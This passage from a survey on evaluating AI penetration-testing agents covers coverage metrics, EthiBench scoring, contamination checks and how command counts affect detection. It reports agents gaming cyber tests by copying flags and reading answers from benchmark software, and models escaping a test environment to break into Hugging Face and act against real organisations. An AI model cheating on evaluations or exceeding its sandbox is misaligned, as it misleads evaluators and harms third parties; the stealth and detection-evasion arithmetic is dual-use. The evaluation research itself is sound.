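*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies owners with this restriction and a limited budget. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the example of an administrator who takes an hour to close an edge and so can close eight in an eight-hour day. When the budget is too small to block every route, the owner can try to make the attacker's shortest remaining route as long as possible. That problem is NP-hard, even though finding a smallest blocking set is easy.

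Closing edges one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step, can also fail. In an example by Guo and colleagues, three entry accounts lead to one machine, and two equally short routes lead from there to the administrator's account. The owner can close two edges. Closing both onward routes would stop attackers from all three accounts. But closing only one of them achieves nothing, because the attacker takes the other, so the one-at-a-time method closes two of the three entrances instead and leaves the third open. An owner who repairs each route as a test finds it, before the other routes are known, risks the same mistake.

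Routes that share no edge may still depend on the same weakness. Suppose one stolen password opens the database from both K and F. Changing it closes both edges and blocks all three routes, so the owner needs one measure, not the two expected from the count of independent routes. Finding the smallest set of measures is much harder than finding the smallest set of edges. Jha and colleagues proved it equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest collection that contains at least one member of every given set. Here, each given set contains the measures that stop one attack. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, use approximate solutions because the problem is NP-complete.

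### Near-identical routes and incomplete lists

A raw count of routes gives too much credit for small variations. Suppose a network has ten routes. Nine share their first and last steps and differ only in which of nine weaknesses the attacker uses in between. The tenth has three edges and shares none of them with the others. Agent A finds the nine similar routes, and agent B finds one of those and the tenth.

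| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| By routes | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| By edges | 11/14 | 6/14 |
| By independent routes | 1/2 | 2/2 |

Agent A looks far better when measured by routes or edges, but an owner who relied on its report could close the shared first step and never learn of the tenth route. Agent B's report shows two separate ways in, but the owner might repair the one weakness Agent B used and leave eight others that an attacker could use instead. The owner would want both reports, but readers can't see this if an evaluator publishes only one of the three measures.

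All three measures also depend on an accurate list of routes, and generated lists can be very inaccurate. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, the paths generated for 24 of the 54 security challenges contained none of the weaknesses that the challenges' creators had listed. On average, 83.9% of the paths were "noise", meaning that they were irrelevant to the listed weaknesses. The paper warns against deleting these paths because some may be real alternatives. But if none of them worked, an agent that found every real route would score only about 16% for coverage.

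Missing routes distort the score in the other direction. If the example network had the accidental step from M to D, it would have four routes, and the logged run's coverage would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. There would still be two independent routes, because only two edges leave O. But the number of edge pairs that block every route would fall from seven to three, and all three would include the step from O to M.

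### EthiBench and the search for every weakness

The most developed test of whether agents find everything counts weaknesses instead of routes. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) presents EthiBench, a public method for scoring penetration-testing agents. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a company that sells such an agent. They used three deliberately vulnerable web applications, for which security researchers had listed 108 weaknesses: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in xben-090. Xben-090 began as a challenge with a single hidden flag. According to Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, scoring by that flag overlooks 18 valid weaknesses.

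The team tested two specialised systems, Strix and PentAGI, each with four language models, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent received the application's address and an instruction to "find and exploit all vulnerabilities". It attacked each application three times, each time from a fresh installation.

To score a run, a small language model, GPT 5.4 Mini, compares each of the agent's reports with each weakness on the list and decides whether they match. Matches can overlap, as when one vague report fits both weakness 1 and weakness 2 while a second report fits only weakness 1. A matching algorithm then looks for the one-to-one pairing that credits the most weaknesses. In this example, it assigns the vague report to weakness 2 and the second report to weakness 1, so both count. A report that fits a listed weakness but is left unpaired counts as a duplicate, and one that fits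 none counts as a false positive.

On 50 reports that experts had labelled, GPT 5.4 Mini made about one mistake on average. This is encouraging, but the 25 true reports in the sample all matched different weaknesses, so the check is a weak test of how well the method separates duplicates from new findings. Conde and colleagues also used the same 50 reports to choose the judge from several models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy.

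Recall is the share of listed weaknesses that an agent found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right, leaving duplicates aside. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The four setups with the highest F1 differed widely in both respects. The recall figures below are approximate because they are calculated from Claude Code's precision and the published differences between the setups.

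| System and model | Precision in one run | Recall in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | about 45% |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | about 44% |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | about 30% |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | about 26% |

Even the best setup missed more than half of the listed weaknesses in a typical run. Strix rarely reported anything false but found only about a quarter of the weaknesses.

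Merging the three runs nearly doubled recall for Strix with Sonnet, which stayed fairly precise and scored higher than every other setup on a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. PentAGI with the same model lost so much precision that its merged score on that measure fell below its single-run average. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* attributes the difference to how much the runs overlapped. On xben-090, 75% of the weaknesses that PentAGI found with Sonnet turned up in all three runs, while Strix's runs overlapped much less.

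Part of PentAGI's loss may come from how EthiBench merges runs. The software's documentation, Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, describes joining the lists of reports without removing repeats. A true report that appears three times then counts once, because the matching treats the other two as duplicates, but a false report that appears three times seems to count three times. If an agent makes the same eight true reports and two false ones in each of three runs, its precision is 8/10 = 80% in each run but 8/14 = 57% after merging, even though it made only two distinct errors. Grouping identical false reports before calculating precision would avoid this penalty.

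Experts periodically update EthiBench's list of weaknesses. They review reports that matched no entry, add those that turn out to be real, rewrite entries that are too vague or too narrow, and rescore earlier runs. The application versions stay the same. Later versions of vuln-bank and paygoat added whole new features, so evaluators have to install the older versions that the list describes. They also patch vuln-bank to remove text saying it is intentionally vulnerable.

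Newer models did better in Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, a later test inside the company's own product. Claude Opus 5 reached an F1 of about 80% in single runs and about 90% over three. DeepSeek V4 Pro found many weaknesses but made so many false reports that merging its runs lowered its F1. When Opus 5 planned the attacks and other models carried them out, the differences between those models shrank sharply. This suggests that deciding where to look limited their coverage more than carrying out attacks did. These results are not comparable with the earlier ones because they use a revised list that Ethiack had not yet published. Ethiack also has an interest in how its product performs.

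None of these scores shows whether an agent found a route. A weakness on EthiBench's list is closer to a single edge than to a route, and an agent gets the same credit for finding it whether or not it leads anywhere. On the example network, an agent scored against an EthiBench-style list would get as much credit for reporting the step from W to B as for reporting the step from K to D. EthiBench's severity score gives 50 points for a critical weakness and 3 for a minor one, but two minor weaknesses that together open a database would still add only 6 points. To measure routes, an evaluator would have to ask the agent to report how its findings connect, and then check those connections.

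### What repeated runs add

Variation between runs is a nuisance when an evaluator wants a precise average, but it helps a search. Suppose an agent takes O-M-K-D in 60% of its runs, O-W-F-D in 30% and O-M-K-F-D in 10%. If it remembers nothing from one run to the next, the expected share of routes found is

(1/3) Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ),

where pᵢ is the chance of taking route i in one run and n is the number of runs. That gives 33% for one run, 62% for three and 87% for ten. An agent that always took O-M-K-D would stay at 33%.

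Evaluators often suppress variation between runs. Dos Santos set every model's temperature to zero, restored the lab to the same state before each run, and reported the median of three runs. That is sensible for comparing typical performance, but a median does not show whether the runs found the same routes. If each run found a different third of the routes, the median would be one third, but a system owner who read all three reports would know every route.

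Overlap between runs can also give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), two runs of an attack system found 10 and 9 of 13 planted scenarios, and 11 between them, so they had 8 in common. The second run thus found 80% of what the first had found. If it also found 80% of everything, its 9 scenarios would imply a total of 9/0.8, or about 11. The true total was 13. Both runs had missed two scenarios that needed several steps in a row, and no comparison of the two could reveal a gap they shared. (The runs also used different configurations, so they were not pure repeats.)

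*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents in general, applies a formula from ecology to the same problem:

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose ten runs take five different paths, with two seen once, one seen twice and two seen three times. The estimate is 5 + 4/2 = 7, so about two paths remain unseen. If many paths appear only once, more runs would probably find new ones.

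However, the estimate covers what this agent might do, not what the network allows. If an agent took O-M-K-D in all ten runs, those runs would not reveal the other two routes. *AgentAssay* also defines a path as a sequence of actions and tools, so two runs that followed the same route with different tools would count as two paths. An evaluator of intrusion agents should match commands to edges before counting routes.

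What repeated runs measure depends on what the agent keeps between them. With a clean network and no memory, they measure how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance. If the agent can read its earlier notes and is told to avoid known routes, they measure how well it plans a search, and three runs could be enough to find all three routes. Its later runs may also take fewer commands because it already knows the network, so their cost ratios should not be averaged with the first run's. Conde and colleagues suggest testing agents with memory but have not done so.

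Restoring the network before each route makes the full search longer. Following all three routes takes 7 + 9 + 10 = 26 commands, compared with 17 for an agent that keeps its access and crosses each useful edge once. But separate runs give clearer evidence that each step worked. If the agent already controls F when it attacks F again from K, the list of machines it controls won't change, so the evaluator has to rely on the log.

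Conde and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, repairing weaknesses between runs, which forces the agent onto new routes and also tests the repairs. In the example network, the owner might close the step from W to F after the logged run through O-W-F-D, then close the step from K to D after a second run through O-M-K-D. A third run could still succeed through O-M-K-F-D. If the owner had instead closed the step from F to D after the first run, closing the step from K to D after the second would have blocked every route.

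## When an agent's route matches a published solution

A cost ratio or coverage score reflects an agent's skill only if the agent had to find its own way through the network. On public practice machines it may not have to, because people who have solved them publish step-by-step walkthroughs. An agent that follows one can get a perfect cost ratio without searching for a route. This is a case of contamination, where a test's solution is in the model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test.

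### How a walkthrough reaches an agent

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes many walkthroughs. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, tested for this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which solvers must find and submit a hidden string called the flag. The models received each challenge's description but not the program needed to find the flag, so skill alone should not have been enough. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the exact flag for two of the 27 challenges from picoCTF, a public contest. No model did so for any of the 61 harder challenges from NYU CTF Bench, another public collection. The models' training data may still have included those solutions, since a model can learn how an attack works without memorising the flag.

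An agent with internet access can also find a walkthrough during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from contamination of the training data. In 2025, CAISI searched its logs of agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 problems from past contests. It found that GPT-5 had successfully used an online solution three times and o3 once, but found no successful uses by the other models. Agents had also discovered one solution in a configuration file that was accidentally left accessible to them.

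In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing agent a web search tool and tested it on NYU CTF Bench. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published write-up in the other eight. In one run, it installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, because human contestants also search the web for techniques.

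The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's cheating rates in cyber evaluations, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates also include kinds of cheating other than using published solutions, such as guessing answers and attacking the test's infrastructure.

A web search usually shows up in the log, but recall from training does not, so the evaluator has to infer recall from the agent's actions. A suspiciously direct route is an obvious first sign to look for.

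### What a matching route proves

The inference runs as follows:

1. The agent took the published route.
2. An agent without the solution would probably have taken another route.
3. So the agent probably had the solution.

The log can show that the agent took the published route, but separate evidence is needed to show what an agent without the solution (a clean agent) would have done. Most clean agents will also take the published route if it is the obvious one. On most of the original MHBench networks it is the only route, so every successful agent will take it, and a match is no evidence that the agent had the solution.

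Bayes' theorem shows how much a match should change the evaluator's mind:

P(contaminated | match) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Here p is the probability of contamination before the evaluator sees the route, m is the chance that a contaminated agent follows the published route, and c is the chance that a clean agent does. Suppose p is 20% and m is 90%. If clean agents take the published route 60% of the time, a match raises the probability of contamination to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If they take it only 5% of the time, a match raises it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

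| Clean agents that take the published route | Probability of contamination after a match | After a different route |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

The evaluator can estimate c by testing agents that cannot have seen the solution, such as models trained before it was published and run without web access. But a few runs are not enough. If none of ten clean runs takes the published route, c could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and a match would then raise the probability of contamination to only 46%. Older models may also choose routes differently from the suspected model.

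Repeating the suspect's run helps less than one might expect. Suppose c is 60% and the agent takes the published route in all five runs. If every agent chooses its route independently on each run, the probability of contamination rises to 65%. But suppose instead that each model always takes the same route, and that this is the published route for 60% of clean models and 90% of contaminated ones. The four extra runs then add no information, so the probability stays at 27%.

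### Measuring how closely two routes match

Real runs often match a walkthrough only in part. Researchers who test how well robots follow directions have developed several measures of partial similarity, and *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reviews them.

Edit distance is the smallest number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. It gives a score between 0 and 1:

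edit score = 1 − edit distance / steps in the longer sequence

Path coverage is the share of steps in the reference path that the agent took, in any order. The version for robots gives partial credit for passing near a point. An attack graph has no obvious equivalent of nearness, so it is simpler to count each step as covered or not.

Suppose someone has published a walkthrough of the example network that takes O-W-F-D.

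| What the agent did | Edit distance | Edit score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took O-W-F-D directly | 0 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Took O-W-F-D with a detour to B (the example log) | 1 | 0.75 | 3/3 |
| Took O-M-K-F-D | 3 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Took O-M-K-D | 3 | 0 | 0/3 |

The agent in the example log scores high on both measures. But it attacked a patched service three times and broke into a machine that led nowhere, which an agent with the walkthrough would have had no reason to do. Neither mistake affects coverage, and the failed attacks don't affect the edit score because they match no edge. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would miss the best evidence that the agent was searching.

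An agent can also raise its coverage by wandering, since one that crosses all eight edges of the example network covers any walkthrough completely. Zhu and colleagues describe a measure that corrects for this by multiplying coverage by a score for the path's length. Another measure, based on dynamic time warping, aligns the two paths in order and adds up the distances between them.

The order of an agent's steps can be evidence that it knew the published solution. If an attack needs five passwords that the agent can collect in any order, there are 120 possible orders, so an agent that repeats the walkthrough's order looks suspicious. The match looks much less suspicious if that order is alphabetical or follows the machines' addresses.

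### Stronger signs than the route

The clearest sign of contamination is that the agent uses a password before it has read anything during the test that reveals it. If the password is a long random string, a clean agent has almost no chance of guessing it, so c is close to zero. A predictable password is much weaker evidence, because agents do guess those, as one did in the Game of Active Directory lab.

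An evaluator can check for this by tracing each secret to where it first appears in the log. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,056 flags that six models had recovered from public challenges. In 72.9% of cases the log showed a real attack, and in another 10.9% the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers could verify. Most of the remaining flags were exposed in the test environment. Only 17, or 1.6%, came from memory or an outside source. In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it found the contest organisers' solution online and took the flag from it.

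For scoring routes, 1.6% is likely an underestimate. Milner and colleagues count a flag as genuine if the agent attacked the target and then read the flag from it, so an agent that remembered a walkthrough and carried out every step would pass. They also tried to separate supported flags from unsupported ones more quickly, using summary statistics of each run. The best statistic scored 0.617, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so none of them could replace reading the log in order.

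Skipping reconnaissance is a weaker sign of recall. An agent that attacks a service on an unusual port without scanning for it may know the port from a walkthrough. According to *Reveree*, EnIGMA's developers looked for runs in which the agent submitted a flag in one step or without analysis, a check that catches only the most obvious recall. Agents that have never seen a solution also skip steps when a task is easy. In *Reveree*'s tests, only 6% of successful picoCTF runs mapped the program's structure, compared with 36% of unsuccessful ones. Some of the successful models may have remembered the answer, but many of the challenges did not require a full analysis.

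Shared arbitrary details and mistakes can be more revealing than a shared route. A walkthrough may contain an odd name for a temporary file, a mistyped address, or a command that does nothing useful. An agent that reproduces one of these has probably read the walkthrough. The evaluator should first check that the detail is not a common default, since many tutorials use the same port numbers and file names.

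An agent may be relying on a published solution even if it shows none of these signs. It may still scan the network first, either because it routinely does so or to check that the walkthrough applies.

### Similarity as a mark of quality

Some evaluators treat resemblance to a human solution as a merit. One example is CTFJudge, the judge in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* that compares each run with an expert's write-up. The six qualities it scores are understanding of the weakness, thoroughness of reconnaissance, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is a weighted sum of these scores, and in the published test the weights were equal:

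index = (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄ + F₅ + F₆) / 6

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it solved 24 of the 50 challenges and Flash solved 32. The paper takes this as a sign of more structured, human-like reasoning. Pro may instead have remembered more of the published solutions, which the paper does not test. The 50 challenges come from NYU CTF Bench, the collection from which the agent in the *CTFusion* study copied flags. Remembered solutions could also raise scores on BraceGreen, which builds its reference graphs from published walkthroughs.

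CAISI uses write-ups to look for a different kind of cheating, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the test instead of the intended weakness. In an early version of its review system, language models compared the logs with the official solutions and flagged successful runs that differed, which people then checked.

A run that follows the write-up exactly would probably get a high CTFJudge score and pass this review, even though such a run is the most likely to depend on a known solution. A run that discovers a new route could lose points on CTFJudge, and the reviewers could flag it. Similarity to the write-up is therefore a fair mark of quality only if the evaluator has other reasons to think the agent did not have the solution.

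### Instructions and internet limits

The simplest way to check whether a model has already seen a published solution is to ask it whether it recognises the target machine. The PentestGPT study in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* did this, and also included machines released after 2021, when the training data of the OpenAI models it tested ended. A model may not recognise a machine's name but still reproduce an attack on it from its training data. A release date also stops being useful once developers train newer models.

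Lee and colleagues told two models not to use prior knowledge of the challenges and to rely only on their own reasoning. Successful attempts fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop largely to contamination, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge.

Limiting internet access prevents most lookups but doesn't affect what a model remembers. CAISI decided to limit internet access in its cyber evaluations to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. Agents could still find answers, because the agent that read a flag from the benchmark's software had obtained that software as an ordinary package.

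### Unpublished networks

An agent tested on an unpublished network cannot remember or look up a walkthrough unless one has leaked, so its result shows what it can do without one. But comparing that result with its score on a public network does not show how much contamination contributed, because the networks may differ in difficulty. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in live contests, where no solutions were public yet. Contamination and harder contests could each explain part of the gap.

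Confidentiality also protects a test only until its release, after which anyone can write a walkthrough. Peng and colleagues note that the company XBOW commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark.

### Changed names and passwords

Changing the secrets takes less work than building a new network. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents on the XBOW challenges, planted a new random flag before each run. This prevents an agent from scoring with a remembered or copied flag, but it can still follow a remembered route to the new one.

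Changing the passwords on a network can also reveal whether an agent knows the published solution. If the agent tries an old password that no longer appears anywhere on the network, it almost certainly got that password from the published solution.

Changing a challenge's name or description tests whether an agent relies on recognising it. *Reveree* took challenges that each model had already solved, renamed them or reworded their descriptions, and ran the models again. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 percentage points with either change, while GPT-5 lost 30 points after renaming and 25 after rewording. On picoCTF, no model lost more than 5 points. Remembered flags cannot easily explain this pattern, because the models produced exact flags only for picoCTF. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because each model had solved the original challenges in a single attempt, and a model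 that succeeds once by luck may fail the same challenge the next time. Rerunning the unaltered challenges would measure this effect.

*Capture the Flags* (2026) generates families of altered challenges that are meant to preserve the original weakness. The evaluator needs a working solution program to check automatically that an altered challenge still works, and some challenges lack one.

If an agent does as well after such changes, it did not depend on the old names or secrets. But it may still have recognised the layout, since the walkthrough's route O-W-F-D would also work on a renamed version of the example network.

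### A blocked route

The evaluator can test whether an agent depends on the published route by closing that route and leaving another open. On the example network, closing the step from W to F blocks the walkthrough's route but leaves O-M-K-D and O-M-K-F-D open. An agent that then reaches the database has found a route the walkthrough does not describe. If it keeps trying to get from W to F after a scan shows the weakness is gone, it may be following the walkthrough, although clean agents sometimes persist with failed attacks too.

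Failure is harder to interpret because the remaining routes may be more difficult. To measure any added difficulty, the evaluator needs to run clean agents on both versions of the network. Suppose that closing the step lowers the clean agents' success rate from 70% to 60% and the suspected agent's from 95% to 40%. The added difficulty probably does not explain most of the suspected agent's 55-point drop, since the clean agents lost only 10 points.

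No published test of an intrusion agent appears to have used this control. It requires a network with at least two routes, so the builders of a single-route network would have to add a second before closing the published one. They would also need to keep the new route out of any public description, or later models could learn it too.

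## Whether path efficiency matters for real-world danger

An agent that finds an efficient route without help has shown some skill, but this does not make it more dangerous on a real network than less efficient agents unless their extra commands would hinder them there. Extra commands use up tokens and time on a test network, and on a company's network they might also give the attack away.

### The case for counting commands

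Path efficiency matters for real-world danger if each command gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker and defenders act on what they notice. An agent that runs needless commands is then more likely to lose its access before it reaches the goal.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if every command carries the same risk r and the risks are independent. The probability that n commands all go unnoticed is then

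(1 − r)ⁿ.

On the example network, the lowest-cost route takes 7 commands, the agent's route O-W-F-D takes 9, and the whole log has 18.

| Risk per command | 7 commands unnoticed | 9 commands unnoticed | 18 commands unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2% | 87% | 83% | 70% |
| 10% | 48% | 39% | 15% |

The wasteful agent is almost as likely to go unnoticed as an agent that takes the best route when each step carries a 0.1% risk of detection, but less than a third as likely when the risk is 10%.

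These probabilities depend on the number of commands, which a cost ratio does not show. The example log has a ratio of 7/18, or 0.39. An agent that used 180 commands on a larger network where 70 would have been enough has the same ratio. But at a 2% risk of detection per command, it would go unnoticed only 3% of the time, compared with 24% for the best route. Evaluators who want their scores to help estimate detection risk should therefore publish the command counts with the ratio.

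### Quiet and loud commands

The calculation treats all commands as equally risky, but some are more likely to be noticed than others. Suppose the owner of the example network closely watches connections from workstations to the database, so that each of the two commands from K to D has a 30% risk of being noticed and every other command has a 2% risk. The lowest-cost route, O-M-K-D, would then go unnoticed 44% of the time, and O-W-F-D 83% of the time. The agent in the example log never used the step from K to D, so all 18 of its commands would go unnoticed 70% of the time. Even if each of its three failed attacks had a 10% risk, the figure would be 54%, so this agent, with a ratio of 0.39, would still be harder to catch than one that earned a perfect score by taking the lowest-cost route.

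Weighting each step by its risk of detection, as *Thinking in Graphs* does, would correct this if the weights were accurate.

The risks of each command being noticed are not independent either. Suppose half of all companies notice nothing and the other half notice each command with a probability of 20%. The average risk per command is still 10%, but an agent that runs 7 commands now goes unnoticed 60% of the time, and one that runs 18 goes unnoticed 51% of the time. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 33 percentage points to 10, because extra commands don't increase the chance of detection at companies that notice nothing.

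A single careless command can also undo an efficient attack. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) describes an agent in a bug-bounty programme, where companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The agent found a working access key, then uploaded a file containing it to the target. This put the key in the target's server logs, and the key was replaced within hours.

Dawson and Wood collected 11 such incidents from real tests and built 14 tasks from them. They sort the mistakes into six kinds. Two kinds, setting off alarms with rapid requests and taking actions that contribute nothing to the goal, concern the amount or pattern of activity and account for three of the 11 incidents. The other four are leaking credentials, making destructive changes, sending identifying information, and mixing private notes into reports. An agent can make any of these four mistakes on the shortest route.

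Eight models attempted each task five times. No model both solved the task and stayed stealthy in more than 54% of its valid runs. The instructions did not mention stealth, so the test measures how stealthy the models are by default rather than how stealthy they can be when an attacker asks for it. The test also has no defenders. Three language models judged the logs, and Dawson and Wood have not yet compared these judges' verdicts with human experts' verdicts. The judges agreed on how agents handled credentials but disagreed on needless actions, the type of mistake closest to path efficiency.

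### From alert to response

Defenders can act only on what their systems flag. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports how AISI tested this on its own cloud platform. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a staging copy of the platform with the same detection systems as the live one. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that reached other users' data.

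A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. This weakens the case that efficiency matters, since extra commands don't raise the risk of detection if they trigger no alerts. A more advanced system did flag some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials, which supports the case because repetition helped expose the agent. AISI does not report how many commands the agent ran for each alert, so the exercise gives no estimate of the detection risk per command.

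Defenders also have to respond to an alert in time. Suppose an agent runs one command per minute and defenders need ten minutes after an alert to cut off its access. An agent that needs 7 minutes finishes before they can act. They can stop one that needs 18 minutes only if one of its first seven commands triggers an alert. If each command has a 10% chance of doing so, the slower agent completes the attack 48% of the time, compared with 15% if any alert stopped it immediately. If defenders need half an hour, they stop neither agent.

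Responders can lose time for reasons unrelated to the attacker's route. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Dawson and Wood, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety guardrails initially blocked these attempts.

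According to Dawson and Wood, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face from there, all to achieve a narrow goal in the test. The attack shows that agents can get into a real company's live systems, but not whether using fewer commands would have helped them. Judging that would require knowing how many of their commands Hugging Face could see and when the first alert came.

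AISI had its own incident that month while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The transfers exposed the agents' activity, which a count of their commands would not have singled out.

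### Cheap attempts against many targets

Even if efficiency makes an attack quieter, an attacker may not need quiet attacks. If each command has a 10% chance of being detected, an agent that uses 18 commands goes unnoticed about 15% of the time. If every unnoticed attack succeeds, attacking 100 similar companies would produce about 15 successes on average. An agent that uses 7 commands would produce about 48, but an attacker with the 18-command agent could match that by attacking about 319 companies.

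Extra attempts are inexpensive. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far. At GLM-5.2's price, 100 attempts would cost $4,600, or about $307 per success if 15% succeeded. These figures cover only tokens, and the 15% success rate is invented, but the price would have to be far higher to discourage a criminal group.

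*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how accessible such attacks have become. RAND, the American research organisation that published the study, had earlier given people capture-the-flag challenges and access to the best chatbots of August 2025. Novices and technically trained participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the people overseeing it did little more than deal with programs that had stopped responding.

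The two studies used different models, and people used those models in different ways, so the results do not show how much of the change came from better models. The studies also do not compare routes. An agent that tried 50 bad ideas in 40 minutes would still have beaten a participant who tried three good ones in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled attackers may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. That danger would exist even if the agents' routes were poor, because it comes from who can attack and how quickly.

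In one observed case, an AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target. In graph terms, it started from a node closer to the goal, so an efficiency score would overstate its skill. But a real attacker could benefit in the same way if a company had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

The argument from numbers has a weakness too, because companies warn each other. Suppose that after the first 20 attacks a security firm publishes a description of the method, and the risk per command at the other 80 companies doubles to 20%. The wasteful agent's expected successes fall from 15 to about 4, and the efficient agent's from 48 to about 26. Efficiency now matters more, since the efficient agent succeeds about six times as often as the wasteful one, up from about three times. An attacker can avoid much of this loss by attacking all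 100 companies at once.

### A single well-defended target

An attacker who wants one particular company's data can't make up for failures by moving on to another company. If each command carries a 10% risk of detection, the efficient agent has a 48% chance of succeeding in one attempt and the wasteful one has a 15% chance. Three independent attempts would raise these chances to 86% and 39%. But defenders usually learn something from an attack they detect, so later attempts are likely to face new passwords and closed routes.

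Running several agents at once doesn't solve the problem, because defenders see their combined activity. If each command has a 2% chance of being noticed, five agents that each run 18 commands against the same network go completely unnoticed only 16% of the time, compared with 70% for one agent alone. The agents may also duplicate each other's work, which adds commands but no new routes.

### The Last Ones and the token budget

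The best-known measurements of long attacks come from The Last Ones, an AISI network of about 20 hosts in four subnets. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI now estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 steps. On a second network, where the task was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

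Later models did much better within the same 100-million-token limit. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and a joint report with its American counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
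|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (at 95% confidence). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in AISI's first results. The overall rise is still clear because the average number of steps also rose.

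These results show that a larger token budget can make up for some inefficiency, but each further gain takes rapidly more tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16 when its budget grew tenfold, which is just under two steps per doubling. At that rate, it would need several hundred times the larger budget to finish all 32 steps. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far, and a model may lack the skill for one of the remaining steps.

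The token budget needed to finish an attack also limits how far an attacker can divide it into small attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it had tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. One attempt with 100 million tokens therefore had a chance of success, while ten attempts with 10 million each had essentially none. A more efficient agent would help a mass attacker because each attempt could use fewer tokens.

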